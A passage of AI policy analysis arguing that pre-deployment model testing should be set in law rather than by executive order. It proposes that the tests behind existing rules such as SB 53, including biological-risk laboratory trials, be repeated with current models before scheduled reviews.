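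A future president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) therefore calls on Congress to define which models need testing before release and for which risks, set deadlines for the reviews, and require some public reporting. Such a law would last longer than the order, so a power to amend it would be even more necessary.

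Laws already require developers to assess new models. Under SB 53, for instance, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. But none of the three rules in the table requires anyone to repeat the tests that first justified it. For biological risks, repeating them would mean running another laboratory trial with current models, ideally with more participants or easier tasks so that the trial could detect a doubling in success. Lawmakers could schedule it to finish shortly before each review date and have someone other than the developers pay for it.
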